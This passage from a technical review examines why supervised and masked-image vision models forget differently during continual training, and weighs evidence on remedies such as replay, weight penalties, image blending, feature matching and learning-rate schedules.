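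To check this, they trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with labels on CIFAR-100 in 20 stages, storing 1,000 earlier images for replay. After each stage, they discarded the classifier and trained a new one on the stored images. Average forgetting was 29.1 points, compared with 50.2 points in their main results for a ResNet-18 that kept its original classifier. A new classifier therefore removed about 21 points of forgetting. Their own comparison understates this reduction because it uses a ResNet-50, which kept its original classifier and forgot 42.9 points.

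They infer that training the features with labels causes only a minor part of forgetting, but 29 of the 50 points remained, more than half. Some of those 29 points could have other causes, because the final classifier had to choose among 100 classes with only about ten stored images of each.

The experiment does not really separate the two kinds of training either. The researchers still trained the features together with a classifier in every stage and replaced that classifier only afterwards. They mainly measured how badly the old classifier fits, the same effect that Davari and colleagues found with retrained probes. Tests of continual pretraining already use a new head, so this effect cannot explain why supervised models forget more in those tests.

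SimCLR was the only method that Lee and colleagues trained without labels during the sequence. With several passes through each stage, it forgot 20.3 points while a supervised ResNet-50 forgot 51.0, but SimCLR's final accuracy was lower (34.7% against 44.2%). They used two other self-supervised methods, Barlow Twins and SwAV, only to pretrain models that they then trained with labels. With replay and a single pass through the data, those models and one pretrained with SimCLR forgot between 46 and 61 points, while the ResNet-50 pretrained with labels forgot 42.9. So self-supervised pretraining gave no protection once the later stages used labels. This counts slightly against the flatness hypothesis, although the models had learned the forgotten classes after pretraining.

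### Heads in masked models

None of these experiments on heads included a masked model, but results from other studies suggest that the head explains only part of the difference in forgetting. BEiT has essentially the same kind of linear head as a supervised vision transformer, yet it forgot much less on iNaturalist. An MAE's eight-layer decoder should be able to absorb far more than a small MLP, but the encoder still lost nearly half its ImageNet accuracy after training on scenes and satellite images.

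BEiT's result fits the second explanation better, since its task stayed the same while the supervised model's may have changed. Researchers could separate the two causes by repeating the iNaturalist experiment with a supervised transformer and BEiT, each in two versions, one with a linear head and one with an MLP head. If the MLP head brought the supervised model's losses down to BEiT's level, most of the apparent advantage of masked prediction would come from the way people usually build supervised models. If a clear gap remained between models with the same head, the training task would be the more likely cause.

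## Whether the same remedies work for both objectives

One way to test an explanation of forgetting is to try a remedy based on it. If a network forgets because old images no longer appear in training, mixing some back in should help. If a newly attached classifier disrupts the encoder, training that classifier on its own first should help. A remedy that works for only one objective could help explain why the two forget differently. Only Yoon and colleagues seem to have applied the same remedies to supervised and masked models on the same sequence, and their results are less clear than they first appear.

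### Weight penalties, stored outputs and blended images

Synaptic intelligence (SI) makes it costly to change weights that mattered in earlier stages. As *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017) describes, it tracks how much each weight's movement contributed to lowering the loss. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) explains how these contributions become a penalty:

importance of a weight = sum over earlier stages of [contribution to the fall in loss / ((total change in the weight)² + ξ)]

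penalty = *c* × sum over weights of [importance × (current value − value after the previous stage)²]

Here ξ is a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero, and *c* sets the strength of the penalty.

Dark experience replay (DER) stores some earlier images with the network's outputs for them and trains the network to keep reproducing those outputs. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) selects the images by reservoir sampling, which gives every image seen so far the same chance of being in the store. A masked model has no class scores to reproduce, so when Möllenbrok and colleagues adapted DER to an MAE, they trained the model to reproduce the encoder's features instead.

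LUMP, introduced in *Representational Continuity for Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2021), blends each new image with a stored one:

blended image = λ × new image + (1 − λ) × old image

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The network then trains on the blends with its usual loss. A masked model therefore has to fill in the hidden parts of something like a double exposure.

The table shows Yoon and colleagues' percentage accuracies on the first group of ImageNet classes. Each cell gives the accuracy after the first stage, calculated from the reported change, and the accuracy after all nine stages.

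| | Supervised, fine-tuning | SimMIM, fine-tuning | Supervised, linear probe | SimMIM, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 65.02 → 71.90 | 59.92 → 73.18 | 39.64 → 33.66 | 12.70 → 17.46 |
| SI | 62.60 → 70.00 | 59.62 → 71.54 | 41.00 → 34.82 | 10.10 → 14.92 |
| DER | 61.63 → 70.57 | 50.55 → 70.10 | 40.45 → 34.59 | 7.06 → 6.22 |
| LUMP | not run | 53.83 → 75.11 | not run | 11.88 → 19.26 |

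LUMP gave SimMIM its best final scores, while DER cut SimMIM's probe accuracy from 17.46% to 6.22%. The DER model scored only 7.06% after the first stage, before there was any earlier stage to forget, so its low final score is mostly a failure to learn good features. This may be because reservoir sampling starts filling the replay buffer during the first stage, which would tie the encoder to features from when it was barely trained.

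The first-stage scores also make LUMP's advantage less certain. Its final fine-tuning accuracy was 1.9 points higher than with no remedy, but its accuracy after the first stage was 6 points lower. If LUMP starts blending only in the second stage, the two runs should have scored nearly the same after the first, and the 6-point gap would mean that runs vary by more than LUMP's final gain. If blending starts earlier, LUMP affects learning from the outset, not just forgetting. With the contrastive model on CIFAR-100, LUMP raised final fine-tuning accuracy from 49.3% to 83.3%, but it was already 30 points ahead after the first group, which also suggests that it does more than reduce forgetting.

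Without a remedy, the supervised model's probe accuracy fell by 5.98 points, the only clear forgetting in the main ImageNet comparison. It fell by 6.18 points with SI and 5.86 with DER, so neither remedy made much difference. DER may have had little effect because it stored only 200 images. If these were divided evenly among nine groups of 100 classes, each group would have had about 22 images, and most classes would have had none. With so little effect on the supervised model, we cannot tell from these results whether masked models respond differently to the remedies.

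### Keeping attention varied during supervised training

Yoon and colleagues also designed a remedy of their own, GLAD, based on their observation that supervised training makes the attention heads in late layers broad and alike. GLAD adds a small trainable adapter to each attention layer. The adapter is meant to handle whatever is specific to the current task, while an extra loss term keeps the heads varied and concentrated:

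extra loss = average over layers of [1 / (standard deviation of entropy across heads + ε) + λ × (average entropy)²]

In this formula, ε is a small constant and λ is a fixed weighting. If a layer has two heads with entropies of 1 and 3, the standard deviation is 1 and the first term is about 1. If the entropies are 1.9 and 2.1, the first term is about 10, so training pushes the heads' entropies apart.

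The models in this test of GLAD began under different objectives and switched to labels for the last four groups of classes. After the ninth group, GLAD had raised fine-tuning accuracy on the held-out group by 1.2 points for the model that started with supervised learning, 1.5 for the SimMIM model and 3.1 for the MAE model. After the sixth group, it had made both masked models slightly worse.

These gains are for new classes, so they show better general features rather than less forgetting. GLAD was active only while all three models trained with labels, so the results don't show whether it helps during continued masked training. Yoon and colleagues do not report results for the adapter without the extra loss, a comparison that would show whether varied attention caused the gains.

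### Replay and the learning rate in masked autoencoders

Replay worked much better for the MAE that Singh and colleagues trained on ImageNet, Places and FireRisk in *Beyond Cosine Decay*. They stored a random 5% of each dataset and mixed those images into later training, using the ordinary masked prediction task. They also tested a different learning rate schedule, with and without replay. The table gives linear probe accuracy (%) after all three stages and backward transfer (points).

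| | ImageNet | Places | FireRisk | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine schedule | 33.39 | 23.40 | 62.30 | −17.91 |
| New schedule | 36.38 | 25.19 | 62.11 | −15.06 |
| Cosine schedule with replay | 54.35 | 31.12 | 61.13 | −3.61 |
| New schedule with replay | 57.50 | 31.53 | 61.50 | −1.37 |

Most of the improvement in final ImageNet accuracy, from 33% to 57.50%, came from replay. Replay raised accuracy by 21 points under either schedule, and the new schedule raised it by 3 points with or without replay.

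The stored five per cent also outnumbered the new images, with about 64,000 from ImageNet and 50,000 from Places against 91,000 in FireRisk. The third stage was therefore closer to training on a mixture of datasets than to training on satellite images with a few old ones added. This shows that a masked model can keep most of its old features if it continues to train on enough old images, and it fits the idea that features survive as long as they still help to predict hidden patches.

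The new schedule has four phases:

1. The learning rate rises in a straight line to its peak.
2. It falls along a cosine curve to a constant level, here a quarter of the peak.
3. It stays there for as long as training continues.
4. It falls exponentially to about a hundredth of the peak, which lets the weights settle and gives a finished model.

The researchers save a copy of the model before the last phase and start training on the next dataset from that copy at the constant learning rate, so the rate never has to rise again. Under the usual cosine schedule, every stage ends near a hundredth of the peak rate, and the next stage raises it a hundredfold.

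Raising the learning rate again is harmful because the weights have just settled near a minimum of the loss on the old images, and without replay all the updates now come from new images. The network still predicts the new images poorly, so its weights change a lot just as the learning rate rises. Large changes are especially damaging because the loss on the old images grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights move.

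A simpler explanation is that the new schedule uses a lower learning rate. In the large experiment, the constant rate was about half the average rate of a cosine stage, so the weights probably moved less. Singh and colleagues found that tripling the constant rate increased forgetting.

However, their small CIFAR-10 experiment suggests that avoiding the renewed rise in learning rate helps by itself. In the run without replay, the new schedule's constant rate was three quarters of the peak, probably above the cosine schedule's average, yet it still led to less forgetting. The table gives average probe accuracy in per cent and backward transfer in points.

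| | Accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine schedule | 58.16 | −17.65 |
| Cosine schedule with 40% replay | 53.98 | −21.55 |
| Cosine schedule with 50% replay | 57.94 | −18.53 |
| Cosine schedule with a weight penalty (MAS) | 50.44 | −19.11 |
| Cosine schedule with Learning without Forgetting | 50.52 | −19.78 |
| New schedule | 60.03 | −12.61 |
| New schedule with 50% replay | 62.16 | −12.61 |

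Replay made the model worse here under the cosine schedule. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the stored images each time the learning rate rose. Masip and colleagues consider this a general risk for self-supervised models, because they train for so many epochs that they see each stored image far more often than supervised models do. However, accuracy differed by 4 points between 40% and 50% replay, and without repeated runs it is unclear how much of that difference was due to chance.

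Two methods from supervised learning, memory aware synapses (MAS) and Learning without Forgetting, each lowered the masked model's accuracy by nearly 8 points without reducing forgetting. MAS is a weight penalty similar to synaptic intelligence (SI), but it judges a weight's importance by its effect on the encoder's output. Learning without Forgetting, in this version, trains the encoder to keep producing its old features.

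### Matching old features on satellite images

The remedy that Möllenbrok and colleagues designed for their MAE, CoSMAE, combines image blending with a more flexible way of matching old features. At each stage after the first, it works as follows:

1. Blend each new aerial or satellite image with one of 1,000 stored images.
2. Average the weights of the previous stage's encoder and the current one in a random ratio, to form a "teacher" encoder that is not itself trained.
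3. Give the current encoder a masked version of the blend and the teacher the complete version.
4. Pass the current encoder's features through a small extra network, the projector, and train them to resemble the teacher's features for the same image and differ from its features for other images.

The projector lets the encoder change its features, as long as the teacher's features can still be recovered from them. Both kinds of mixing draw their ratios from a distribution that favours extremes, so in about half of all cases, at least 90% of the mixture comes from one of the two images or encoders.

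The table shows precision on the separate aerial test set, in per cent, when Möllenbrok and colleagues removed parts of the method.

| | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 60.33 | 61.29 | 61.12 |
| Blended images only | 62.82 | 63.25 | 63.83 |
| Mixed teacher only | 65.59 | 67.17 | 66.93 |
| Both parts | 67.19 | 68.44 | 67.68 |

The teacher accounts for most of the gain. Other remedies helped the same MAE much less. Ordinary replay, DER, LUMP and elastic weight consolidation (EWC, another penalty on changing important weights) scored between 61.26% and 63.06%. Projected functional regularization, which also matches old features through a projector, reached 66.32%.

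CoSMAE probably did not achieve its gain by preventing forgetting. The untreated model's score never fell by more than 0.2 points, so there was almost no forgetting to prevent in this test. CoSMAE's lead was also about as large after the second stage as after the fourth, but it should have grown as stages accumulated if it came from protection against forgetting.

Another possible explanation for CoSMAE's good results is that step 4 adds a contrastive loss to an MAE. Contrastive losses tend to produce features that suit a nearest-neighbour classifier. The researchers could check this by using a teacher made only from the current encoder's weights. If the gain remained, it would not require the old weights.

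### Matching old features on medical images

Ye and colleagues observed clear forgetting, and their method, MedCoSS, reduced it. After each stage, they cluster the images (or reports) by their features and keep the five nearest to each cluster's centre, about 5% of the data. During the next stage, the model learns the new data by masked prediction. On the stored data, it instead learns to match the features of a frozen copy of the previous encoder. The method also blends stored examples of the same kind with each other to add variety.

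After the CT stage, accuracy on the chest X-ray task fell by 0.9 points with MedCoSS (from 95.3% to 94.4%) and by 5.3 points without any remedy. These scores were measured after the whole network had been fine-tuned on labelled X-rays, so the benefit of MedCoSS remained even after that further training.

In their ablation, a model that repeated the masked prediction task on a random 5% of the old data finished all five stages at 85.32% on chest X-rays, only 3 points above a network trained from scratch. Matching old features on the stored data raised this to 92.16%. Selecting the data by clusters brought it to 93.76%, and blending to 94.31%. Without feature matching, selecting by clusters did not help on this task.

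So it mattered what the model had to do with the old images, and having them available was not enough. A model may be able to reconstruct a small set of familiar images even after losing many of its earlier features. Feature matching preserves those features directly, including useful ones that reconstruction does not need, like those that Maye-Lasserre and colleagues' encoder lost.

Singh and colleagues' MAE, however, kept most of its accuracy by repeating masked prediction on old images. They stored more photographs, and their training stages differed less than X-rays and three-dimensional scans do. Ye and colleagues also found that ordinary replay got worse when they increased the store from 1% to 5% of the data, which they attribute to conflicts between kinds of data. Even MedCoSS did worse on four of five test datasets with a 10% store than with a 5% store.

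Feature matching failed in Singh and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and succeeded on medical data, possibly because the features were matched on different images. Learning without Forgetting normally matches old features on new images, which can prevent the model from changing features that it needs to change. MedCoSS matches them only on old data.

### The cost in learning new data

A model that never changes forgets nothing, so a remedy also has to let the model learn. Masip and colleagues conclude that weight penalties sometimes improve retention but make models worse at learning from new data, as does matching features without a projector.

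There is little evidence on masked models, but most of it is consistent with this. In Yoon and colleagues' three CIFAR-100 runs, SI lowered SimMIM's average fine-tuning accuracy on the held-out group from 86.17% to 83.50% and barely changed the supervised model's (70.47% to 70.93%). These differences are about the size of the spread between runs or smaller, so they are only weak evidence that weight penalties hinder masked training more.

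Replay lowered the FireRisk score of Singh and colleagues' MAE by 1.2 points under the cosine schedule and by 0.6 under the new one. An untrained encoder probably scores about 55% on FireRisk, so 1.2 points could be around a sixth of the model's gain over an untrained encoder. The new schedule itself lowered the ImageNet score by about 0.6 points right after training on it, and scores on the later datasets by about 0.3 or less. MedCoSS showed no such loss on its last kind of data, pathology images. It scored 95.76% on a pathology task, compared with 95.62% for a model trained only on pathology images.

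How much replay hinders learning from new data may depend on the learning rate schedule. In experiments with language models, *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) compared ways of introducing a fixed amount of mathematical text into training on web text. Mixing the two improved the final result on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout training, but worsened it when the rate was constant. Because the amount of mathematical text was fixed, mixing meant starting on it earlier, which helps if the learning rate is high at that point and low later. Measurements of replay's effect under one schedule may therefore not hold under another.

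CoSMAE also took longer to train, at 13.77 hours compared with 10.08 for the plain MAE and 10.16 for LUMP, mainly because the teacher has to process every image too.

### Remedies that help only on some tests

How researchers test the encoder can affect whether a remedy seems to work. Sun, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Representational Continuity with Supervised Continued Pretraining*, trained supervised ResNet-18 models on sequences of classes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then tested them on every task using 10% of its labelled data. The table gives average accuracy (%) over the two datasets.

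| | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 77.64 | 88.30 | 93.46 |
| SI | 85.87 | 90.91 | 91.05 |
| DER | 84.78 | 90.68 | 93.26 |
| Classifier trained first | 83.95 | 90.20 | 93.74 |

SI was best on the first two tests but worst after fine-tuning, where it fell 2.4 points behind the model with no remedy. DER's 7-point lead with nearest neighbours disappeared after fine-tuning. Neither method would have helped someone who planned to fine-tune the encoder. The fine-tuning scores may partly reflect relearning, which can't be ruled out without a comparison with an untrained network.

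The remedy in the last row freezes the encoder at the start of each stage while the new classifier trains, then trains both together. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 71.27% to 79.24% in Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour test with the full training data, almost matching SI's 79.63%. It does this without storing old images or penalising changes to the weights. Some of the damage in supervised training therefore seems to come from the random classifier at the start of each stage, which sends poor updates into the encoder. A masked model avoids this problem if it keeps its decoder between stages. A masked model that starts each stage with a new decoder, as Ye and colleagues' does, might also benefit from training the decoder first.

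Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, found that adapting to a few examples can change how methods rank. They trained supervised networks on up to 20 tasks in a row. Without further training, plain sequential models did far worse on old tasks than models with replay, but they nearly caught up after adapting to five examples. They improved much more on these tasks than on tasks they had never learned, which suggests that much of the old knowledge was still there. On the long sequences, EWC kept old tasks well but became markedly worse at adapting to new ones.

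Researchers have yet to run the equivalent test on replay, the most successful remedy for a masked model. Singh and colleagues found that replay saved 21 points of ImageNet accuracy in their MAE, but they measured this only with a linear probe. Fine-tuning the models trained with and without replay on a small labelled subset of ImageNet would show how much of that difference remains once the encoder can adapt.
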